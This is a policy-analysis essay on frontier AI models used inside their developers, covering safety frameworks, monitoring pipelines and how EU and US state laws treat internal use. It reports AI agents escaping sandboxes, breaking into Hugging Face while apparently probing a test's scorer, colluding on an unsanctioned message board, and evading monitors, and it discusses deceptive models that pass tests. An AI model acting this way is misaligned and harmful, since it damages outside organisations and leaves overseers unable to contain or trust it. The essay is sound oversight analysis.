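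Contractors and outside experts are also hard to classify as internal or external users. OpenAI counts contractors as personnel in the security rules of its Frontier Governance Framework. According to Pistillo, some researchers go further and call a model internal even if the company has given a few external experts access, while *AI Behind Closed Doors* reserves the term for use exclusively by the developing organisation. A definition based on personnel also fits automated agents poorly, since an agent can use a model thousands of times a day without being a member of staff.

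Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, counted misuse by internal users among the risks of deployment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to extend its reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that had reached its advanced research-automation levels. OpenAI uses nearly the same phrase for cyber capability but gives no figure for "large-scale". The term might cover either three thousand employees using a chat assistant or three engineers running ten thousand agents, though the second is probably more dangerous.

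### How far ahead internal models are

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 estimated that the most advanced models inside developers were about two months ahead of the most advanced public ones. That fits what developers have disclosed about individual models. Anthropic's staff used an early Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic gave staff several late-training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which they used increasingly widely.

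Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, internal models with a two-month lead can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as public ones can. The monitoring and security that a developer built for its public models may not be adequate for the models its staff use internally.

The lead of internal use over public release also grows when a developer holds a model back. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and its staff will have the model to themselves for longer if they keep using it in-house. Withholding a model to protect the public can therefore lengthen the period in which only the developer's internal rules apply. For some models, that period may never end, since a company can keep a model for its own use permanently.

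### Protecting the weights

Frameworks cover theft more consistently than any other danger during internal use. A model's weights are on the developer's servers from the start of training, so a thief could take them before release. OpenAI requires its High security controls for any model with High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, including during development.

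These controls include access limited to what each job requires, logging, checks on suppliers, and staff on call around the clock to respond to intrusions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds encryption of unreleased weights, approval by more than one person, and screening of employees and contractors. OpenAI also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that most of the High controls are general principles, so outsiders can't judge how secure the company is. He wanted OpenAI to publish results, such as a statement that skilled testers tried a given attack and failed, and to make it very hard even for staff to download the weights. OpenAI later mentioned multi-party approval, which partly addresses the download concern. His complaint about results still applies to both frameworks,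 because a list of controls doesn't show how well they work against a determined thief.

### When models do the research

The case for relying on restricted access is weakest for research automation, because the danger would arise inside the developer's own laboratory, even if no customers used the model. A model that does much of the work of building its successor could speed up progress until new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them.

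Developers measure this ability in different ways. The table covers OpenAI's current thresholds, the levels Anthropic used before it rebuilt its policy in 2026, and the levels in DeepMind's 2025 framework.

| Framework | Threshold for research automation | What the developer must do in-house |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Apply High security controls |
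| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2 as amended in 2025, lower level | Full automation of an entry-level, remote-only researcher's job | Strengthen security and make a written case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable |
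| Anthropic, version 2 as amended in 2025, upper level | Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling | Strengthen security further |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates; at a higher level, full automation of any Google team working on AI | Review a safety case before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's Critical threshold has an early indicator and a late one. The late indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must last for several months, and in three months the company could produce about three new generations. It would then be declaring the threshold crossed by a model it had already replaced. The early indicator, a superhuman research agent, is meant to prevent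 this, but OpenAI doesn't specify how it would test for one.

At the High level, OpenAI asks only for security. Its table includes no safeguards against a misaligned model, even though a model at this level might be writing code for the systems that monitor it. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that internal use of such a model would trigger misalignment safeguards. OpenAI partly addresses this in a list of abilities it is still researching, which includes undermining safeguards, for instance by planting flaws in their code. If OpenAI finds that ability in a model with High capability, it may require safeguards that hold up against it, but it lists this only as a potential response.

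This threshold may soon matter. Pistillo recounts that OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, meaning that its system could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That same month, it judged Astra to be below High in self-improvement. The two claims are compatible, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But crossing the High threshold would have added little protection, because OpenAI already had to apply the same security controls for Astra's cyber capability.

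Meta names three areas of catastrophic risk in its framework: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Research automation isn't one of them, although a company could treat it as a route to loss of control. Meta (2026) presented the framework as covering a broader range of risks than the rules it replaced.

### Models that act against their developer

OpenAI's clearest rule on misaligned models requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of any model that reaches High capability in cybersecurity. This is because a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring could damage OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. For example, a developer that tests for biological risk inside a sandbox needs to know that the model can't tamper with the test.

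OpenAI accepts five kinds of evidence that misalignment won't lead a model to cause severe harm. The developer can argue that the model can't cause the harm on its own, that it reliably acts on human values, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitoring would stop it, or that its environment prevents it from doing damage. As with malicious users, one or more of these arguments must cover each plausible route to harm.

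Stein-Perlman had little confidence in evidence from the model's behaviour. A deceptive model could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only very rarely, so its test results and past conduct would look the same as a safe model's. He thought monitoring and containment were more promising, though he expected OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws. His worry is a reason to test monitors against models deliberately trained to misbehave, which OpenAI lists as one possible check.

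OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also sets three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At Tier 3, it outperforms leading experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement, and attaches no specific safeguards to them. They are not remote, however, since Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor.

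DeepMind's February 2025 framework instead bases its thresholds on the reasoning skills a model would need to get around oversight. At the lower level, it proposes automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Once a model can scheme in ways that people can't follow by reading its reasoning, DeepMind treats further safeguards as a matter for research. A developer whose model crossed that threshold would have no established safeguard to apply, even if it withheld the model from customers.

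Anthropic's Risk Reports under version 3 of its policy cover misaligned models and accelerated research, two dangers that apply even when only staff have access. Anthropic also ran a 24-hour alignment review of an early version of Mythos Preview before making it widely available to staff. A day of testing can catch crude problems but may miss the rare reckless behaviour that Anthropic found in early versions.

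In 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During "limited, monitored internal use", staff saw it behave in unwanted ways. OpenAI concluded that persistence gives a model more chances to misbehave, including in ways that tests built for shorter tasks may not reveal.

OpenAI then put the model back into internal use with new safeguards. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to do better. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if the model seems to be bypassing a limit, and alerts the user. The user can then decide that the alarm was false and let the model continue, but the user is often the person waiting for the work to finish.

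### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that a model can do serious harm before release is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unreleased models that OpenAI was testing broke into the company between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack and moved to contain them.

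METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. So the incident shows that ordinary pressure to do well on a test can end in a break-in at another company, but not that the models wanted to harm Hugging Face.

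OpenAI had not released any of these models, and no customer misused them. Giving no outsiders access would have satisfied an exemption for internal use, even during the attack. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended, which is almost as worrying, because a developer that relies on containment has to know when containment has failed.

One incident can't establish how often this happens, but there were others in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar sandbox escapes in internal testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The 19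 actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

All of these cases come from tests, many of which ask a model to hack, which makes trouble more likely than in everyday office work. But everyday work can involve real accounts and live systems, which test environments are supposed to exclude.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's allegation in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The significance of that number will depend on how the state counted incidents, since it could include minor ones.

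### OpenAI's changes of 18 August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

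Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical cyber capability. Astra had taken no part in the attack.

OpenAI also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI watched models more closely when staff were working with them, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so the definition of internal use can matter in practice.

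Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates Sol as High in cybersecurity, so the rule applies below the Critical level at which the Preparedness Framework first requires safeguards throughout development. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, for any purpose.

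The monitoring starts with small classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

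If everyone meets these targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system detects it. That is much better than a week, but hundreds of agents can do a lot in an hour. The targets also apply only from the time of detection, so they give no protection against behaviour the system misses.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The proportion varies a good deal between tasks, and it isn't a share of OpenAI's total computing. The extra computing helps explain why a company might not monitor everything voluntarily, particularly if its competitors don't.

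Anthropic at first took a different view, arguing that it need not pause its most capable models as long as the measures described in a 186-page risk report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By 31 August, however, Anthropic had announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

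### After the August changes

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's November statement, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This shortens the response once someone decides to act, but it doesn't help staff with the harder problem of recognising a dangerous run.

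OpenAI now keeps frontier training environments off the live internet. But once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it wider internet access and connect it to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI monitors all tool use at this stage, though it has to rely more on the model's own alignment, because isolating the model would defeat the purpose of using it.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the decision to before release or internal use, and it would have covered the models in the July test if they were still in reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI described the proposal as early guidelines, and the Preparedness Framework contains no such rule.

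In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose initial assessments concern training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use. Another is that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable, which matters because finding no attempts is weak evidence if monitors could miss them.

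thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead grants access according to what each assessment needs. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

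## When EU law treats a restricted model as placed on the market

Apollo can examine OpenAI's internal models because OpenAI agreed to it. The EU's AI Office has legal powers and doesn't need a developer's agreement, but most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin only when the provider places the model on the Union market. It is fairly clear that a developer has done this when it gives a model to a European partner, but much less clear when only its own staff in Europe use the model.

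### Three legal terms

The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines three relevant terms. *Making available on the market* means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use on the Union market, as part of a commercial activity and with or without payment. *Placing on the market* is the first time a provider does this. *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer (a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority) or for the provider's "own use in the Union".

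The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product that combines a model with an interface, tools and other software. A provider can place either on the market but can put only a system into service. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, makes the same distinction. Under these articles alone, a developer that never supplies its model to anyone else has at most put a system into service, and the duties for general-purpose models do not apply.

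The distinction matters because the stricter duties on systemic risk fall on providers of models. Duties for systems depend mainly on what the system is for, and the heaviest apply only to high-risk uses such as education or credit scoring. An internal coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. If an internal system triggers only the duties for systems, the AI Office gains little from them.

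### Why a few outside users can be a market

The legal definitions for placing a model on the market do not require a public offer, a price or a minimum number of customers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists the Commission's examples of ways to do so, including through an API, a cloud service, a physical copy or a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. The last of these could involve a single customer. Vetting that customer first makes misuse less likely, but the developer has still supplied the model.

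The supply must be part of a commercial activity, which the Act does not define. Pistillo uses the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. A company that lets partners use a model for free, in return for feedback or in the hope of later sales, fits that description. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing partners would therefore not keep the programme outside the definition. A one-off gift from a non-profit laboratory to a university would be harder to classify. The Blue Guide recommends judging non-profit organisations case by case, considering factors such as how regularly they supply goods and what they intend.

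The model must also be supplied on the Union market, which, according to the Blue Guide, requires that it be intended for end use in the Union. If an American bank's contract for a restricted model allows its Frankfurt office to use the model, the developer has probably placed it on the Union market. An employee opening the model in Frankfurt against the rules should not have that effect. Pistillo cautions that the meaning of "on the Union market" in the AI Act remains unclear.

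### Internal processes in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission set out its interpretation in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the Commission's General FAQ on the guidelines, a provider can place a model on the market without giving any outsider access to it, if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

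Either condition is enough. A software company that runs its customer support on an in-house model could meet the services condition. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants in Spain could meet the rights condition, even if its products do not depend on the model.

The Commission's test comes from Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain its purpose. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the model duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission treats internal use outside this exception as placing the model on the market.

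That step is open to challenge, because a model can fall outside the exception without meeting the definition of being placed on the market. A developer could argue that this is true of its internal model, since it has supplied the model to nobody. The Commission can reply, with good reason, that the exception would be pointless if internal use could never trigger the duties.

The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, assessing each case individually. A developer that disagrees with them may have to defend its view in court.

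### Pistillo's argument for covering internal models

Pistillo's commentary, in its version of May 2026, offers a way to reach internal models through the Act's own text and recitals. His argument has five steps:

1. A developer that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, and Article 2 applies to providers inside and outside the EU.
2. The definition of an AI system does not depend on who uses it, so an internal coding agent is an AI system.
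3. The developer puts that agent into service when it makes it available for its own use in the Union for its intended purpose. If the developer built the agent for staff, staff use is the intended purpose.
4. Staff rarely work with a bare model. To be useful, it needs an interface, tools and access to code or computing power, and adding these makes it part of a system.
5. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then begin.

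Suppose a developer gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent that runs on an unreleased model. On Pistillo's argument, the developer's duties for the model begin when the agent becomes available in Dublin, even if the public release comes six months later or never happens.

The argument matters most for models that a developer never plans to sell in Europe. If the Act covers a model, its provider must assess systemic risks across the whole life cycle, including development before release. A developer that plans a European launch therefore has to consider earlier internal use. Without such a launch, the developer may have no duties under the Act unless internal use itself triggers them.

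Pistillo also argues that exempting general-purpose models and the internal systems built on them would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems built on narrower, weaker models but not those built on its most capable ones, which could do more harm. This is a reasonable argument from the Act's purpose, though he accepts that legislators may have wanted lighter rules for models than for systems.

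Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that "placing on the market" could itself include making a model available for use in the provider's own business. An EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines commercial activity to include a trader's use of goods in its own business. He finds this argument less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

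The drafting history also counts against the shorter argument. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, defined putting into service to include own use "on the Union market", but the final text has "in the Union". The change may have been only a tidying of the wording, but it suggests that legislators did not consider a company's use of its own system to be a market transaction.

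### The weak points in the argument

The fifth step is the most vulnerable, because it relies on a recital. Pistillo cites EU case law under which a recital may help interpret a legal rule. But elsewhere in his commentary, he rejects a broad interpretation of Recital 109, on scientific research, because a recital cannot depart from the articles. A developer could use that principle against him. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first supply on the Union market, and Recital 97 arguably changes that definition by extending it to in-house use. The best answer is that Recital 97 only explains what counts as supply, but the Court of Justice would have to accept that reading.

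Recital 97 also limits his conclusion, because an exception for purely internal processes comes directly after the sentence the fifth step depends on. If that exception applies, building a model into an internal system does not trigger the duties unless the Dublin engineers' work is also essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights.

The recital's next sentence, that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", supports Pistillo's side. Because it follows the exception for internal use, "always" could mean that these models cannot benefit from that exception. But "relevant obligations" could also mean only the duties that apply once a model is on the market. "Always" would then remove other exemptions, such as the one for open-source models, which the Commission does not extend to models with systemic risk.

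The position of the sentence makes the broader interpretation plausible, but the Commission's FAQ applies the same test to internal processes whether or not the model poses systemic risk. A regulator would have to go beyond its own published explanation to cover every frontier model in internal use.

### The research exemptions

Developers could rely on three other provisions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a provider developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only to improve AI.

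Pistillo interprets the exemption narrowly. On this reading, a model that also drafts legal memos or answers customers would not qualify, because it has more than one purpose. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and leaves other systems used for research within the Act. Pistillo distinguishes scientific from product-oriented work by borrowing from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

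In AI, scientific research could include training a small model with a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it. Product-oriented research would include using an internal model to make a company's chips run more efficiently or to fix the training process for its next product. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on a huge scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A general discovery about how models learn may also be used in the next commercial model.

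Even so, the word "sole" is a serious obstacle to exempting a general-purpose model. The answer is less clear for a specialised research system built on such a model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether the system could be exempt when the model inside it was not made only for science.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. According to Pistillo, this covers work that people do on the model, not research that the model does for them, and the exclusion ends once staff start using the model for real work. His interpretation assumes that staff use puts a system into service, and Article 2(8) cannot by itself settle whether it does. A developer might describe six months of internal use as testing, and the Act doesn't state precisely which activities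 before deployment are exempt.

The third provision is the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their placement on the market. Read literally, this exclusion would mean that an internal research model is not a general-purpose model and that its developer has no duties for it. Recital 97 narrows the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, a condition missing from the article. A developer that also used its model to prepare invoices would have to rely on the article's broader wording to claim the exclusion, and explain why the recital shouldn't limit it.

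### Five cases

The table shows how these rules apply to a developer based in California whose model has systemic risk. In each case, the model has no other users.

| Who uses the model | Has the developer placed it on the EU market? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in California only | Almost certainly not | Largely settled, if no product for Europe depends on the model |
| Staff in a Paris office | Depends on their work and on the word "always" in Recital 97 | Open |
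| Staff or agents writing code for a product sold in the EU | Probably, if the model is essential to the product | Open, though the Commission has stated its view |
| 40 partners, one of them European | Yes | Settled, apart from what makes a partner European |
| Outside evaluators only | Probably not | Largely settled while they only test the model |

Use by the staff in California involves neither supply on the Union market nor own use in the Union. The remaining possibility is Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a company that automates AI research abroad and shares the results with its European staff. But this provision concerns systems, so it would not by itself trigger the duties for models. The law firm CMS raises a more awkward example in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic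 risk caused by AI models*, in which someone uses a model that is blocked in Europe to hack computers there, and considers the legal position unclear.

A Paris office makes it much easier to show that the developer has put a system into service, because the staff's work closely matches the phrase "own use in the Union". Whether the model has been placed on the market is harder to determine. If the office uses the model to choose between job applicants, this affects the applicants' rights and so meets the Commission's test. If it uses the model to summarise meetings, the developer can claim the exception for purely internal processes, unless that exception is overridden by recital 97, under which models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. Using the model for research on its successor falls between these examples. The number of staff makes no difference,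 since the Act sets no minimum.

When an internal model writes code for a product sold in the EU, whether the model counts as placed on the market depends largely on what "essential" means. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, is a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models. According to Pistillo, it improved Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of the models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Google could presumably have kept providing its services without those improvements, so the agent was useful but perhaps not essential. A company whose agents maintain a product that its engineers can no longer maintain alone would find that much harder to argue.

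Location also complicates this case. If the model stays in California and only finished code reaches European customers, the developer can object that it supplied a product but not the model. The FAQ's test does not specify where the internal process must take place. The objection would be much weaker if engineers in the EU used the model to write the code.

If a developer gives 40 partners access to a model, the model is placed on the EU market even if only one partner is European and none of them pays. The duties apply to the model, so the developer cannot limit its risk assessment to the European contract. The outcome is less certain if the only European link is an American partner's office in Milan. The developer's intentions and the terms of access would matter, so there is reason to state in the contract where the partner may use the model.

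CMS suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for testing before a model reaches the market if it needed to justify Glasswing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Glasswing probably did not count as such testing. Article 3(57) gives this some support because it defines real-world testing as temporary testing meant to check a system against the Act's requirements, while Glasswing partners were looking for flaws in their own software. But that also makes it hard to call their work testing of the model at all. They were using the model for the purpose for which they had received it, and a European partner doing so would be using a model on the Union market.

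Outside evaluators have a better claim to the testing exemption, because their purpose is to examine the model. No provision names them, so their position depends on what they do. An evaluator that kept the model for security work for its own clients would be a partner in practice. Testing on live systems would also be riskier for the developer, because under Article 3(57) real-world testing is not treated as placing a system on the market only if the developer meets the conditions in Articles 57 or 60.

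### Whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly American companies in April 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic did not name most of the recipients in its announcement, so some may have been European.

The AI Office was talking to Anthropic at the time as part of the Code of Practice. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the office did not answer when asked whether those talks covered Mythos or whether it had access to the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The UK's AI Security Institute, outside the EU, had already published test results.

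In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the Commission had tried for weeks, without success, to get access. Officials nevertheless took a measured tone at a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, according to IAPP. Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and the cybersecurity agency ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

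OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, with the AI Office and with businesses and governments under an EU Cyber Action Plan, according to The Parliament Magazine. A model that European businesses can use under such a plan is on the Union market, however carefully OpenAI selects those businesses.

By late May, Commission officials were preparing to visit Anthropic in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that they would ask the company to make Mythos available to the bloc, which suggests they did not think it was already available there. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing and become the first EU agency to get the model. An ENISA source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA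 access to its Mythos model*) that this was not yet confirmed, and another source said the terms for secure access were still under discussion. Bloomberg reported that by September ENISA was testing the successor, Mythos 5.

None of these reports names a European organisation that had Mythos Preview before June. Anthropic had therefore probably not placed it on the Union market through its partners, unless one of the unnamed recipients was European or an American partner's European office had permission to use it. If Anthropic's own employees in the EU used the model, Pistillo's argument would apply, subject to the exception for internal processes.

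ENISA's access to Mythos 5 looks like testing if the agency received the model only to assess it, but ENISA was a European user if it joined Glasswing as a partner to use the model on its own systems. The distinction may not matter, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model and Anthropic released it to the public in June. If that release included the EU, the model was on the market regardless of what ENISA did with Mythos 5.

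The Commission's reported statements about Mythos Preview concerned its risks and the EU's access to it, and did not settle whether Anthropic had placed it on the market. Regnier said in April that the Code obliged Anthropic to mitigate the risks, but signing the Code does not bring a model within the Act's scope.

Farrell (2026) argued in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the EU's power to enforce rules was an advantage over Britain, whose institute tested Mythos Preview quickly but could not regulate its release. However, the EU can enforce its rules only if the Act covers the model. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview out of the Union entirely, the EU would have had little legal power over it, even though the model could find flaws in software that Europeans use.

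## What counts as deploying a model under US state laws

EU law leaves it unclear whether use by a company's own staff places a model on the market. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are clearer because they define deployment as giving a third party access, which excludes use by the developer's own staff. Large developers still have duties for internal use, but these mostly consist of following rules that the developers wrote themselves.

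### Which models and developers the laws cover

The three laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed 10^26 after staff have started using it. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning six months later, the laws would cover the model only from the second stage.

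Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner), had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This distinction matters most for models that stay in-house, because only large developers must write a safety framework and only they face the main civil penalties. A start-up that had raised billions but sold almost nothing could run a model above the compute threshold for its own purposes and have to do little more than report serious incidents and keep its statements about catastrophic risk truthful.

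### The definition in California

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines deploying as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" for "use, modification, copying ...". A developer therefore deploys a model even if it only lets a partner send questions to the model on the developer's servers, without giving the partner a copy of the weights.

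California's definition of deployment sets no minimum number of users and doesn't mention payment or the public. Anthropic therefore deployed Mythos Preview under that definition when it gave its Glasswing partners access. The transparency report due by the time of deployment must cover the same items whether the model goes to forty partners or millions of customers.

California's definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer therefore does not have to publish the report when it gives a model to a laboratory for testing before launch, or to a contractor who rates its answers for training. Without this exclusion, developers would have to publish their findings before outside testers had started work, which would give developers a reason not to invite them.

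A developer's own staff are not a third party, and two other passages in the statute confirm that their use of a model is separate from deployment. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and the rules on frameworks refer to a decision to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

### Internal use in California

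A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, three of which apply even if nobody outside the company can use the model. The developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. It must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. It must also send summaries of the internal-use assessments to the state.

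The statute does not define "extensively", so each developer defines it in its own framework. A developer could base its definition on the number of staff using the model, the computing power used, or the importance of the systems the model can change. A definition based on staff numbers could exclude use by five engineers running thousands of agents, which is probably the case the legislature should worry about most. California's attorney general could object, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes. But the statute requires developers only to describe their approach, which makes a poor definition hard to challenge.

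The word applies only to the review that precedes a decision, while the duty to assess and manage risk covers internal use on any scale. If twelve engineers try out a model for two weeks, the developer may be able to skip the formal review, but its framework must still address the risks of that use.

It is less clear whether a developer's own tests are internal use. The definition of "deploy" has an exclusion for evaluation, but it concerns third parties. There is no matching exclusion for internal use, although legislators did exempt evaluations elsewhere. For example, a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to elicit deception has not caused a critical safety incident. The lack of an exclusion for internal use suggests that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test were in internal use under the statute. OpenAI could reply that it was measuring the agents,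 not using them.

By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This mandate does not cover the terms "deploy" or "extensively".

### New York before and after the amendment

New York's legislature began with a much wider definition. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which passed in June 2025, deploying included "to use a frontier model". The exceptions were training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. Staff who used an internal model to write the company's software would have been deploying it. On a literal reading, staff who used it to build its successor would have been deploying it too, because the exception covered only development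 of "the frontier model" itself.

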